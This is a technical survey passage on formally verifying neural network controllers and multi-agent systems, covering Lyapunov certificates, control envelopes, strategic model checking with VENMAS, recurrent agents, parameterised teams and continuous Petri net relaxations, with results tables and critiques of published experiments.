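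The other remedy is to leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. In the example above, seven pieces on each side cover everything from 1 down to below 0.01. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) gives a theorem on what this proves for continuous-time systems. Suppose V falls at a rate of at least κV wherever it is between two levels c₁ < c₂, and the motion never points outwards where the larger level set meets a side of the box. Then both level sets are invariant, and every run that starts in the larger one enters the smaller one in finite time.

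Li and colleagues say this essentially proves convergence, since the inner set is small in practice. But the state might circle inside the inner set forever or settle at a point near the equilibrium instead of at it. This doesn't affect safety if the inner set contains no bad states. Proving exact convergence requires a separate argument, for example from the linearised dynamics near the equilibrium.

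Discrete-time systems need an extra check, because a run could jump out of the inner set in one step from a state that the verifier never examined. A continuous run can't leave without crossing the set's edge, where V is falling. For discrete-time systems, the verifier should also prove that each step from the inner set ends in the inner set, or at least in the outer one. Unlike the decrease condition, this can hold with some margin, so a relaxation can prove it.

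### Training the controller and its certificate together

A controller trained in the usual way comes with no Lyapunov function, and a simple one may not exist. Most recent work trains a Lyapunov function V together with the controller. V is either a quadratic function or a small network, built so that it is 0 at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, which leaves only the decrease condition to verify.

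Yang and colleagues use counterexample-guided training. They follow the gradient to search for states that violate the condition, adjust the controller and V to remove those violations, and repeat. The search takes little compute but isn't guaranteed to find every violation, which is harmless because α,β-CROWN checks the final result. Training also needs a term that rewards a large region. Otherwise it could satisfy the condition by making V larger than ρ almost everywhere, which leaves a level set too small to be useful.

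Removing individual counterexamples doesn't necessarily make the bounds tight. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses certified training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the verifier's bounds. The method divides the box into thousands of pieces and, after every pass through the data, splits the pieces it still can't prove. When training ends, α,β-CROWN starts from these pieces, so it doesn't have to find a good division again.

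The table compares the two methods on discrete-time systems. The last two columns give the volume of the certified region found by Shi and colleagues, first relative to the region of Yang and colleagues and then as a share of the box, calculated from the published volumes.

| System | State variables | Time, Yang and colleagues | Time, Shi and colleagues | Relative volume | Share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
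| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 25 s | 2.2 s | 2.4 | 79% |
| Path following, small steering limit | 2 | 34 s | 3.6 s | 1.3 | 39% |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | 94 s | 5.3 s | 2.0 | 52% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | – | 8% |
| Planar vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 16 s | – | 0.9% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16 | 1.0% |
| Planar quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 | 0.1% |

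When the controller can't measure the whole state, a second network estimates it. The estimation error adds variables, so the pendulum appears in both a two-variable and a four-variable version.

Comparing volumes in high dimensions makes the improvement look larger than it is. An eight-dimensional region with 164 times the volume of another is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. Similarly, a box with 0.1% of the volume of a larger eight-dimensional box is still about 43% as wide on every side.

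The times leave out training, which took Shi and colleagues between 2 minutes and 2 hours and was often slower than the counterexample method. Some of the saving therefore comes from moving work from verification into training. The pieces saved from training matter most for the largest system, where verification without them hadn't finished after 12 hours. Even with them, α,β-CROWN examined 2.7 billion pieces, compared with 14,196 for the first pendulum in the table. (For the six-variable quadrotor, Li and colleagues give a speed-up of only 5 times, whereas the times in the table imply 80. The smaller figure probably comes from an earlier version of the experiments.)

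Bound propagation has also become faster than mixed-integer programming on the larger of these problems. Yang and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on networks that Wu and co-authors had trained and verified with a mixed-integer solver in 2023. The times were similar for systems with two variables, but α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds instead of 448 for the cart and pole, and 217 instead of 1,935 for the vertical take-off aircraft. They also found that the earlier code had skipped parts of the aircraft's box, which made the proof for the aircraft invalid. After they corrected the code, the old training method no longer produced a controller that passed verification.

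All these systems have at most eight variables. Two obstacles to handling more are splitting the state space and finding useful training data. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* points out that the states that converge fill a vanishing fraction of the box as the dimension grows, so random samples almost always miss them. Its method uses gradients to search for informative states and enlarges the training box as the certified region grows. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on neurons as well as inputs during training, but they haven't tried it.

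### Checking the network against a proved envelope

VerSAILLE, a method from Teuber and colleagues, analyses the dynamics and the network separately. It begins with a control envelope, a rule that defines which actions are allowed in each state. The user first proves, with a theorem prover for differential equations and discrete choices, that any controller obeying the rule keeps the system safe forever. The proof also supplies an invariant set. The user then checks that the network chooses an allowed action in every state of that set.

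For example, suppose a car with a simplified cruise controller is closing on the one in front at v metres per second and can reduce this closing speed at up to 5 m/s². It needs v²/10 metres to stop closing, so the invariant set consists of the states where the gap is larger than that. Full braking is always allowed. If the controller acts every half second, holding the closing speed uses up v/2 metres before the next decision, so holding is allowed only when the gap is larger than v²/10 + v/2. At v = 10, the car needs a gap of more than 10 metres to be in the set and more than 15 metres to hold its closing speed. The verifier must check that the network never holds the closing speed when the gap is between those two values, and do the same for every other v and every other action.

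This question contains no time steps or differential equation, but its answer covers all time, including the moments between decisions. The verifier analyses the network only once, so its errors cannot build up over repeated analyses. The conditions contain squared terms, so Teuber and colleagues needed Mosaic, their exact method for polynomial conditions. On cruise control, the check took 47 to 300 seconds.

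A network that fails the check may still be safe, because the envelope may forbid some safe actions. A failure therefore needs further investigation, for instance by simulating the run.

This method produced the aircraft collision avoidance result described earlier, in which two of eight networks were proved safe. Jeannin and co-authors had already proved the envelope safe for aircraft. The two networks that passed apply when the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. For each of the other six, Teuber and colleagues found the first violation after 2 to 83 minutes and took 3.7 to 5.5 hours to list every region of inputs with a violation. The lists ranged from 5,259 to 49,428 regions, and could help with retraining or show where a fallback controller should take over.

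These proofs are narrower than "safe for all time" suggests. They don't cover the advice "clear of conflict", and when Teuber and colleagues let the other aircraft climb or descend instead of flying level, a partial search found violations in the two proved networks as well. The previous advice determines which network runs next. If a proved network advises a climb, an unproved one takes over, so proofs for two of the eight networks don't guarantee that the whole system is safe.

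Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well on average, but the check showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because of gusts that rarely occurred in training. They say a shortage of networks that are safe for all time now holds back further case studies.

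## Fixed teams of neural agents

When several neural agents share an environment, the next state depends on what all of them do. For a team of three, let x(t) be the joint state, oᵢ the function that gives agent i its observation, and πᵢ its policy. Then

aᵢ(t) = πᵢ(oᵢ(x(t))) for i = 1, 2, 3
x(t+1) = f(x(t), a₁(t), a₂(t), a₃(t))

A verifier can encode the team's behavior over several time steps as one constraint system by copying the encoding of every policy once per step. The copies for step t take their inputs from x(t), and the dynamics combine their outputs into x(t+1), which supplies the inputs for the next step. For three policies with 100 ReLUs each, 10 steps need up to 3 × 100 × 10 = 3,000 0–1 variables. The actual number is usually lower because stable neurons need none. Giving every agent the same network doesn't reduce the count, because each copy has different inputs.

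This count applies to claims about every run of the team. Checking whether some of the agents can force an outcome, no matter what the others do, takes many more copies.

### Neural perception and programmed actions

*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) models such a team as a neural interpreted system. Each agent has a private state and a percept, which is its latest reading of the environment. A ReLU network produces the percept, and ordinary program rules list the actions the agent may take given its private state and percept. At each step, each agent picks a permitted action, the private states and the environment change, and the networks read the new environment. Every part must be piecewise linear, so curved dynamics must first be approximated, and a proof may cover only the approximated system, as with the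 pendulum's trained sine.

The example has two aircraft, the "ownship" and the "intruder". Each carries VerticalCAS, a prototype collision avoidance system whose networks advise the pilot to climb, descend or do nothing. The advice is the percept, and the pilot's acceleration is the action. In the model, the pilot chooses between two accelerations for each piece of advice.

The properties are expressed in a logic of strategies limited to a fixed number of steps. One property is that the ownship has a strategy that puts the aircraft more than 100 feet apart vertically after k steps, whatever the intruder does. A weaker one is that the intruder can't prevent this separation. Under the stronger property, the ownship must choose an acceleration that works against every choice by the intruder, while under the weaker one it may choose after seeing the intruder's move.

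To check the stronger property, the tool, VENMAS, searches for a starting state that violates it. From such a state, the intruder has a damaging reply to every acceleration the ownship could choose. The MILP therefore contains a separate successor state for each ownship acceleration, and 0–1 variables select the intruder's replies. The number of successor states doubles at each step, so five steps need 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62. Each one requires evaluating both aircraft's networks, which have 315 ReLUs each, so the MILP encodes about 39,000 ReLUs in total. Checking a claim about every run would need only five successor states and 3,150 ReLUs.

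Relaxing this program is sound, even though the property says that a strategy exists. The program lists the ownship's actions one by one, and the 0–1 variables describe only the networks and the intruder's replies. Letting these variables take fractional values can add false counterexamples but can't remove real ones, so if the relaxed program has no solution, the ownship has a strategy.

VENMAS can also generate a separate MILP for each combination of intruder replies and solve them in parallel. Under the paper's definitions, checking the stronger property this way requires 4 MILPs for one step, 64 for two, 16,384 for three and over a billion for four.

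### Results for two aircraft

In the tests, the ownship initially descends at 5 feet per second while the intruder climbs at the same rate. The table shows the time in seconds to settle the stronger property with a single MILP, for four starting heights of the intruder relative to the ownship. A dash means the solver reached its one-hour limit.

| Steps | −30 ft | 10 ft | 50 ft | 90 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
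| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 4 | – | – | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 5 | – | – | 9.6 | 9.2 |

The separate programs timed out on every four-step query, as expected given how many there were. They did better when one quickly produced a counterexample. Solving them one after another settled the three-step query from −30 feet in 59 seconds.

These queries leave out most of the encounter, since the aircraft are 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation and the longest query covers 5 seconds. In all four starts, the aircraft are already within 100 feet of each other vertically, so the property holds if the ownship can get clear by step k, even if it doesn't stay clear afterwards.

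The logic also lets the ownship's strategy depend on information that its pilot lacks in the model. The pilot's local state contains the climb rate and the latest advice, but not the intruder's height. Yet a strategy can choose different accelerations in two situations that look identical to the pilot, such as climbing if the intruder is below and descending if it is above. A positive answer therefore shows that a good acceleration exists in each situation, but not that the pilot could identify it.

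### Complexity and undecidability

Akintunde and colleagues prove that checking these bounded strategic properties is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They also prove that it is in coNEXPTIME, the class of problems for which every "no" answer has a certificate checkable in exponential time. The exact complexity is open.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) show in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* that the same bounds hold for a single agent in an unpredictable environment, for a logic that can mix "in every run" with "in some run". The hardness proof encodes formulas that alternate between "for all" and "there exists". The problem is easier without that alternation, and checking that one agent stays safe in every run for a fixed number of steps is coNP-complete, the same class as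 checking a network on its own.

Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can decide every case. In the proof, an agent and its environment simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. One real number holds the tape to the left of the machine's head, and another holds the tape to the right, with one decimal digit per symbol. If the left part is 0.12 and the machine adds a 2 next to the head, the number becomes (2 + 0.12)/10 = 0.212. Multiplying by 10 and subtracting 2 removes the symbol. Choosing the right digit takes a few ReLUs, so each step is piecewise linear. An algorithm that could always decide whether the system ever reaches a given set could therefore also decide whether the machine ever halts, which no algorithm can do for every machine.

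This holds even for one agent with one starting state in a fully predictable environment. Invariant sets can still prove some systems safe for all time, but no sound method can determine whether every system is safe.

### What the single-agent tests show about bounds

In one example from the 2021 paper, merging outcomes made the bounds too loose to be useful. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a 3 × 3 grid of ice with two holes. Because the ice is slippery, the agent may move in the direction it chose or to either side. The model represents its position with nine numbers, a 1 for the occupied square and a 0 for each of the others. When a single MILP covers all three possible outcomes of a move, the number for each of the three squares can range from 0 to 1. The relaxation then allows the agent to be partly on several squares at once, and the ranges become looser as they pass through the network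 again.

With the single MILP, proving that the agent avoids the holes for eight steps took 3,476 seconds, and nine steps timed out. Writing a separate program for each sequence of outcomes kept every position exact and reduced the eight-step proof to 10 seconds. (FrozenLake is useful for comparing encodings, but it hardly needs a MILP. It has nine positions, so running the network on each of them would settle the safety question for all time.)

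The single MILP was faster, by contrast, on an earlier version of VerticalCAS in which only the ownship manoeuvres. The pilot has three possible accelerations, giving up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences over ten steps. Starting from a climb rate of −19.5, the single MILP proved safety at each of the ten steps in under half a second, while the separate programs needed about 170 seconds for the tenth. The bounds on height and climb rate stayed tight even when the outcomes were merged, so separating them had little benefit.

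The competition tools tested what appears to be the same system, but under at most two fixed rules for the pilot. Akintunde and colleagues cover every sequence of the three accelerations at that climb rate, although a real pilot could choose values in between. Starting climb rates near the boundary between safe and unsafe were much harder to check. From a climb rate of −40, the ten-step query took 1,761 seconds, and from −43.5 it timed out.

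### Agents with memory

A policy that sees only the current observation can't tell how fast something is moving if it observes only its position. A recurrent network can, because it keeps a hidden state h from one step to the next:

(action, new h) = r(observation, h)

Hosseini and colleagues add each agent's hidden state to the system state. The earlier constructions then apply, but relaxation error can accumulate in the hidden state.

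Their worked example is a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1] and a memory z that starts at 0:

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z)

Since y₁ never exceeds y₂, z is always 0. Interval arithmetic, however, only bounds y₁ above by 1 and y₂ below by 0, so its bound on z rises by 1 per step and exceeds 2 at the third step. The triangle relaxation bounds y₁ − y₂ above by 1/2, so its bound on z rises by 1/2 per step and exceeds 2 at the fifth step.

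Their method first propagates bounds through time. If these bounds don't settle the question, it builds an exact MILP recursively, adding variables and constraints one time step at a time. Before solving, it uses the propagated bounds to replace stable ReLUs with linear equations, a technique they call adaptive splitting. In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ equals x₁ + x₂ and needs no 0–1 variable.

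They tested this on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft from the Gymnasium library, with a policy of two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property limits the craft's tilt after a given number of steps. The table compares the running times of their method and two earlier ones, in seconds, for three tilt limits.

| Steps | Unrolled network, 2019 | Recursive MILP, 2023 | With propagation and splitting, 2025 |
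|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–15 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 336–394 | 193–287 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

The gain over the 2023 method is between two and four times at nine and ten steps, although Hosseini and colleagues describe it as about an order of magnitude at the longer time bounds. The gains are larger in the first few steps, where bound propagation alone gives an answer in a fraction of a second.

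### Properties without a time limit

To verify that the system is always safe, Hosseini and colleagues look for an invariant set in two ways. The first is to collect reachable sets until a new one adds no states, much as Bacci and colleagues did. The second is to start with every possible state, including unreachable ones, and apply the step repeatedly. If every state that results after m steps is safe, then every run is safe from step m onwards, and they only need to check the first m steps from the real starting states.

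On the cart and pole, the tool took 5 to 12 seconds, depending on the angle allowed, to prove that a policy with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced forever. It took under 3 seconds to show that a policy with one layer of 16 units fails at every angle. Both results are for piecewise linear approximations of the equations.

For a third policy, with one layer of 32 units, the table reports a proof in 41 seconds for the strictest angle limit but a timeout for a looser one, even though proving the strictest limit also proves the looser one. The Lunar Lander table has a similar oddity, so the columns of both tables may be in the wrong order.

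A counterexample to "the system eventually reaches its goal" is a run that never reaches the goal. One way to show that such a run exists in finitely many steps is to find a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal and can therefore repeat the same loop forever. The environment and every agent's memory must return to exactly the same values. The search also needs the exact MILP, because the relaxation might allow a loop that no real run can follow.

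The algorithm as printed tests only whether the set of possible states at one step overlaps the set at an earlier step, but the MILP must also require the two matching states to belong to the same run. Suppose a cart starts anywhere between 0 and 10 and moves forward by 1 at each step. It will reach position 100, but its possible positions are [0, 10] at the start and [1, 11] one step later. These overlap, so the printed test would report a lasso.

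This matters for the pendulum experiments, which check whether a swinging pendulum eventually gets close to upright. If the code uses the printed test, a "false" answer from the lasso search isn't a proof. These queries were also slow, taking 32 to 183 seconds for a policy with 10 units. For a policy with two layers of 10 units, three of the four queries timed out.

The multi-agent test was Simple Spread, from the PettingZoo library, in which two or four agents try to cover an equal number of landmarks. Each agent had two recurrent layers of eight units. The two properties tested were that the first agent keeps returning to some landmark and that it reaches one and stays there, both within time limits of up to nine steps. Solving time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps allowed.

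The text reports that the agent satisfies "reaches and stays" but not "keeps coming back". With the time limits as defined, the first implies the second, so the labels are probably swapped. Neither property concerns collisions or whether the team covers all the landmarks.

### When the agents' observations are slightly wrong

Work on multi-agent reinforcement learning usually treats the environment as random. Hosseini and colleagues name this as the main difference from their setting. Their proofs cover every outcome the environment permits, however unlikely, and give no probabilities. Linear relaxation can also certify, without modelling chance, that small errors in the agents' observations don't change what a trained team does.

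In a team of four agents, for example, each agent might choose the highest-scoring of five actions. For each agent, a verifier computes a lower bound on the difference between the chosen action's score and each of the other four, over every observation within the permitted error. If all 16 bounds are positive, no combination of permitted errors changes any agent's action. The verifier doesn't need to check all 5⁴ = 625 joint actions, because each agent chooses separately given its own observation.

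If the environment is deterministic and the certificate holds at every step of a run, the whole run and its reward are unchanged. If one agent could switch to a second action, the verifier has to follow two next states, and the number of cases can multiply at later steps. A certified team can still choose bad actions, and even crash every time, because the certificate only shows that its actions stay the same.

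VENMAS uses bounds on actions to similar effect. If the bounds show that a piece of advice can't have been given, the tool leaves out the network that would run after it.

### One small problem per agent

In many teams each agent responds to only a few others. A lorry in a convoy may react to the lorries directly ahead and behind but not to the one at the far end. Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023), in *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use this to avoid analysing the whole team at once. They assume linear dynamics, in which agent i's next state depends on its own state, its neighbours' states and its own action:

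xᵢ⁺ = Aᵢᵢxᵢ + (sum of Aᵢⱼxⱼ over the neighbours j) + Bᵢuᵢ + wᵢ

Here wᵢ is a known outside input. The action uᵢ is the sum of the outputs of one ReLU network per neighbour, clipped to the actuator's limits. The method combines these networks into one larger network that takes the agent's state and its neighbours' states as input. It then encloses each agent's next state separately, using boxes around those input states, and repeats this at the next step. An extension allows some uncertainty in the matrices.

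The relaxation is a semidefinite program based on Reach-SDP. For ten agents with 100 neurons each, splitting the problem replaces one large matrix with ten small ones and cuts the number of different products from half a million to about 50,000. Gates and colleagues report that the split version outperforms treating the team as one system on a platoon of vehicles and a power network. The split doesn't depend on semidefinite programming, so a method such as Reach-LP could use it too.

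The separate boxes lose any relation between the agents, such as the gap between two cars. Boxes led to a false crash report in Bacci and colleagues' cruise control problem for this reason. Using the gap as a state variable avoids the problem for two neighbouring cars. Errors can also spread, because an agent's loose box is an input to its neighbours' verification problems at the next step.

### Checking agents in pairs

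A team is collision-free if no two members collide, so a verifier can check each pair separately. A team of ten has 45 pairs, but each check involves only two policies, however large the team is. For each pair, the verifier takes the relative positions d that count as a collision as the target and computes backwards the sets of relative positions that could lead there. A pair that starts outside these sets is safe for the number of steps covered.

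The difficulty is that a third agent can change how the pair behaves. Suppose robots move along a line and collide if they are less than 1 metre apart. Each robot stays still unless another is closer than 2 metres, and then it moves 2 metres away from the nearest one. Any two robots on their own are safe, because they stay still if they start at least 2 metres apart and both retreat if they start between 1 and 2 metres apart.

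With three of these robots at −1, 0 and 2.5, the middle robot retreats from the one on its left and ends up at 2. The robot at 2.5 has no other robot within 2 metres, so it stays put. The two are now half a metre apart, so the team has a collision even though all three pairwise proofs are correct.

Pairwise proofs cover the whole team if no other agent can influence the pair. Otherwise, the verifier must account for every move the others could cause the pair to make. In this example, either robot might move 2 metres in either direction at any step, so the distance between them could shrink by 4 metres. The backward set grows from |d| < 1 to |d| < 5 after one step and |d| < 9 after two. This is sound for any number of other robots, but most of the track is soon classified as dangerous. Tighter bounds on what the others can cause would shrink the set, but they require some information about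 where the others are.

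## Systems with any number of agents

A proof for ten agents doesn't cover eleven, and checking team sizes one by one would never finish because there are infinitely many. Kouvaros (2023), in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, notes that verifying a system for every number of agents is undecidable in general. Many systems do have a cutoff, a team size beyond which no further checking is needed because the results up to that size determine the results for all larger teams. When a system has no cutoff, the cause is often a cycle that it can repeat only a limited number of times, where the limit depends on the exact number of agents.

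The cutoff results applied to agents without neural networks, and Kouvaros listed systems with any number of neural agents as future work. A year later, *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) gave a method for a restricted class of these systems.

### Agents that can't count

Every agent in their model is a copy of one template. Like the agents in VENMAS, the template has a private state, a percept from a ReLU network, and program rules that list the permitted actions.

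The restriction limits how agents affect each other. An agent's next private state can depend on its own state and action, the environment's action, and the set of actions taken by the team, but not on which agents took an action or how many did. For example, an agent can find out that somebody stood guard, but not whether one agent did or fifty.

All copies also start in the same state, so they can diverge only when the rules allow more than one action for a percept. The robots on a line from the previous section don't fit this model, because they start in different places and react to each other's positions.

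### The zero-one agent

The method replaces any number of agents with a single artificial agent, the zero-one agent. Its state marks each template state 1 if at least one agent occupies it and 0 otherwise, so it does not record how many agents are in each state.

Members of the crowd in the same state can choose different actions. If the rules allow both guarding and resting in some state, the agents there may all guard, all rest, or some may guard while others rest. So for every occupied state, the zero-one agent picks a non-empty set of permitted actions. These sets determine which actions the rest of the team observes and which states the crowd occupies next.

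A property usually refers to a few particular agents, such as "agents 1 and 2 are alive after five steps". Let m be the number of agents it mentions. The abstract system consists of m ordinary agents, the zero-one agent and the environment. Kouvaros and colleagues prove three theorems about it:

- The abstract system can reproduce every run of every real team with more than m agents.
- For any number of steps b, some real team can reproduce everything the abstract system does in b steps.
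- A larger team can reproduce every run of a smaller one.

For the first theorem, it is enough to record which states the other agents occupy. The third theorem holds because an extra agent can copy an existing one without changing the set of actions.

A rough argument for the second starts with pᵇ agents in addition to the m named ones, where p is the number of possible actions. Whenever the zero-one agent picks several actions for a state, the agents in that state split as evenly as possible among those actions. Each group shrinks by a factor of at most p per step, so no group becomes empty within b steps. With two actions and five steps, at most 32 extra agents are needed.

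### Properties of every run and of some run

Adding agents adds runs and removes none, so a universal property, which must hold in every run, can stop holding as the team grows but can't start to hold. If the abstract system satisfies the property, so does every team of more than m agents. Otherwise, some real team violates it, and so does every larger team. Kouvaros and colleagues also check the real team of exactly m agents, but this seems unnecessary because, by their third theorem, a property that holds in every run of m + 1 agents also holds in every run of m.

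If an existential property, one that must hold in some run, holds for a team, it also holds for every larger team. A property that fails for m agents may still have an emergence threshold, a team size from which it always holds. The search for a threshold can stop at a team large enough to reproduce the abstract system for the required number of steps, because if the property fails there too, no threshold exists.

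Both procedures require a limit on the number of steps, because without one the problem is undecidable even for a single neural agent. The property may still refer to a particular step. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, where agents can act one at a time, the logic has no "at the next step" operator, because it would allow properties that count the agents, making the problem undecidable.

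The zero-one agent leaves out the number of agents, but the theorems make the answer to the question about all team sizes exact. VENMAS then encodes the networks exactly as MILPs, which Gurobi solves with the 0–1 variables kept as integers. None of these steps is a linear relaxation. Relaxing the 0–1 variables would be sound for the universal properties but not for the existential ones.

### The guarding game

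Kouvaros and colleagues tested the method on a colony that needs guarding. Each agent has a health between 0 and 4 and starts at 3. At every step, an agent that guards loses 2 health, and an agent that rests gains 1 if another agent is guarding and loses 3 if none is. An agent dies when its health reaches 0.

The network takes the agent's health as its only input, has two hidden layers of four ReLUs, and outputs one score for guarding and one for resting. Kouvaros and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in a game with four copies of itself. The percept determines whether the agent volunteers. A volunteer may guard or rest, while any other living agent can only rest.

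Two agents can't both survive three steps. If one guards first, their healths become 1 and 4. The healthier one has to guard next, which leaves both at 2. At the third step, any agent that guards dies, and if neither guards, both die. If both guard first, both are left at 1 and at least one dies at the second step.

Three agents can survive by taking turns. Their healths go from (3, 3, 3) to (1, 4, 4), (2, 2, 4), (3, 3, 2), (1, 4, 3), and then back to (2, 2, 4), where the cycle repeats. The guard always has a health of 3 or 4, so this works forever if the network makes agents volunteer at those two values.

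The table shows whether some run keeps two particular agents alive for the given number of steps, and how many seconds the solver took. A dash means the solver reached the one-hour limit.

| Agents | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes, 0.09 | no, 1.5 | no, 5.5 | no, 61 |
| 3 | yes, 0.13 | yes, 0.3 | yes, 0.5 | yes, 133 |
| 4 | yes, 0.5 | yes, 1.2 | yes, 2.3 | yes, 4.3 |
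| 5 | yes, 1.2 | yes, 3.4 | yes, 18 | yes, 96 |
| 6 | yes, 5.1 | yes, 18 | – | – |

For three to five steps, the emergence threshold is three agents. Once three agents succeed, every larger team does too, so the rows for four or more agents aren't needed to prove this. Kouvaros and colleagues included them to show how solving time grows with team size. The growth is uneven. The five-step query took 133 seconds with three agents and about 4 seconds with four.

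The universal property that two or three particular agents survive in every run is false after one step, because every agent drops from 3 to 0 if nobody guards. The solver took 0.7 seconds to establish this for two agents and 1.8 seconds for three. At step five, it took 21 seconds for two agents and 2,197 seconds for three. The queries for steps three and six timed out in both cases, but the property is also false at those steps because the game's rules don't allow dead agents to revive.

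These experiments show that the procedure runs, but they give little evidence of how far it scales. The network has eight hidden neurons, and the health has only five possible values, so a short program could answer these queries by listing the possible states.

### Replacing agents with counts

An older method relaxes the number of agents rather than their decision rules. It applies when each agent has finitely many states and agents in the same state are interchangeable. The team's state is then a list of how many agents are in each state.

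Suppose agents can move from state A to state B only in pairs. If x is the number of times a pair moves, the counts a and b change to

a′ = a − 2x
b′ = b + 2x

In general, a list of counts M changes to

M′ = M + Cx

where each column of the matrix C gives the effect of one kind of move, and x lists how often each kind occurs. This is the state equation of a Petri net, a standard model of concurrent systems in which tokens (here, agents) move between places (here, states).

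If each move takes two agents from A to B, three agents starting in A can never all reach B, because at least one always remains. The state equation is 3 − 2x = 0, where x is the number of moves. It has no whole-number solution, but x = 1.5 is feasible in a linear program, which allows fractions.

With six agents, the same solution doubles to x = 3, so three pairs move and everyone reaches B. The fractional answer, which was wrong for three agents, is therefore right for six.

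### Moves in a possible order

Some solutions of the state equation cannot be carried out even by a larger team. Suppose an agent can move from state A to state C only by meeting an agent already in C. If every agent starts in A, the state equation has a solution in which each agent moves to C once. But no agent can move first, because C is empty, however many agents there are.

The same problem can arise at the end of a run. Suppose an agent can leave C only by meeting another agent in C, which stays behind. If all agents start in C, the state equation allows all of them to leave, but the last one cannot because it has no other agent to meet there.

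A continuous Petri net removes these false solutions by following the moves in order, while still allowing fractional amounts of each. A move can happen to the extent that the agents it needs are present, so half an agent in each of the required states allows half a move. Fraca and Haddad (2015), in *Complexity Analysis of Continuous Petri Nets*, showed how to decide quickly whether such a net can get from M to M′. It can do so exactly when some list x of non-negative amounts satisfies three conditions:

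1. x solves the state equation.
2. Starting from M, the net can make every kind of move in x, at least by a small amount.
3. The same is true backwards from M′, with every move reversed.

Checking the second condition takes no arithmetic. The check starts by marking the states occupied in M and considers only the moves that x uses. Whenever all the states that one of these moves needs are marked, it marks the states the move leads to, and it repeats this until nothing changes. The condition fails if some move in x never becomes possible. As with the zero-one agent, only the set of occupied states matters, because a small enough amount of a move never empties a state.

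The whole test takes polynomial time but can still be slow. According to *Separators in Continuous Petri Nets* (2022), a net with m kinds of move requires on the order of m² linear programs, so a net with a thousand kinds of move could require about a million.

### When scaling makes the relaxation exact

Suppose fractional moves take a team from M to M′, and let k be a common denominator of all the amounts. A larger team starts with k times as many agents in every state. Where the fractional run makes half of a move, the larger team makes that move k/2 times, which is a whole number. At each step it has k times as many agents in every state as the fractional run, so it always has enough to make the next moves, and it ends at kM′.

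Conversely, if a real run takes kM to kM′, dividing every amount by k gives a fractional run from M to M′. So a fractional run exists exactly when a real run takes kM to kM′ for some k. The relaxation is therefore an exact test of whether some multiple of the team can make the change, but not of whether the team itself can.

The multiple may be very large. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin, 2020) shows that the number of digits in some suitable k is polynomial in the size of the problem, so k can be exponential in that size.

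They also ask when every large enough team can get from one state to another. They call the team size from which this holds a cut-off, although it is closer to an emergence threshold than to the cutoffs described earlier. For nets in which moves can't form a cycle, they prove that a cut-off exists exactly when the state equation has both a solution in non-negative fractions and one in whole numbers, which may be negative. The whole-number solution can use only moves that the fractional one uses.

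If agents can move from A to B only in pairs, moving one agent requires 2x = 1, where x is the number of pair moves. This equation has the fractional solution x = 1/2 but no integer solution, so there is no cut-off, and teams with an odd number of agents always fail. If agents can also move in threes, y times, the equation becomes 2x + 3y = 1, which has the fractional solution x = y = 1/5 and the integer solution x = −1, y = 1.

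Multiplying the fractional solution by 5 gives a solution that moves five agents, with one pair and one triple. Adding the whole-number solution replaces the pair with a triple, so six agents move. If n and n + 1 agents can both succeed, so can any team of n² or more, because it can split into groups of those two sizes that move one after another. Here n = 5, so this guarantees success for 25 or more agents, although in fact any team of two or more can succeed.

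For general nets, the algorithm also has to check the order of the moves, but it still runs in polynomial time.

### What scaling can't multiply

The argument holds only if every part of the system grows with the team. Suppose the agents have a single gatekeeper who can open either the east gate or the west gate, but not both. In the relaxation, half a gatekeeper goes to each gate and both open. Opening both in the real system would take two gatekeepers, but doubling the number of agents still leaves only one.

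Adding a leader, a single agent with its own states, makes the exact problem much harder. Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin report that deciding whether a cut-off exists takes polynomial time without a leader, but with one, no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time. Requiring an exact number of agents has a similar effect. Deciding whether some team can put at least one agent in a given state takes polynomial time, but deciding whether some team can put exactly one there is as hard as the general reachability problem for Petri nets.

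A verifier can treat the leader as a single, indivisible agent and let only the counts of the other agents be fractional. Balasubramanian, Hague and colleagues (2025) note in *General Decidability Results for Systems with Continuous Counters* that reachability is then NP-complete. Because of this relaxation, the verifier may find a run that no actual number of agents can produce.

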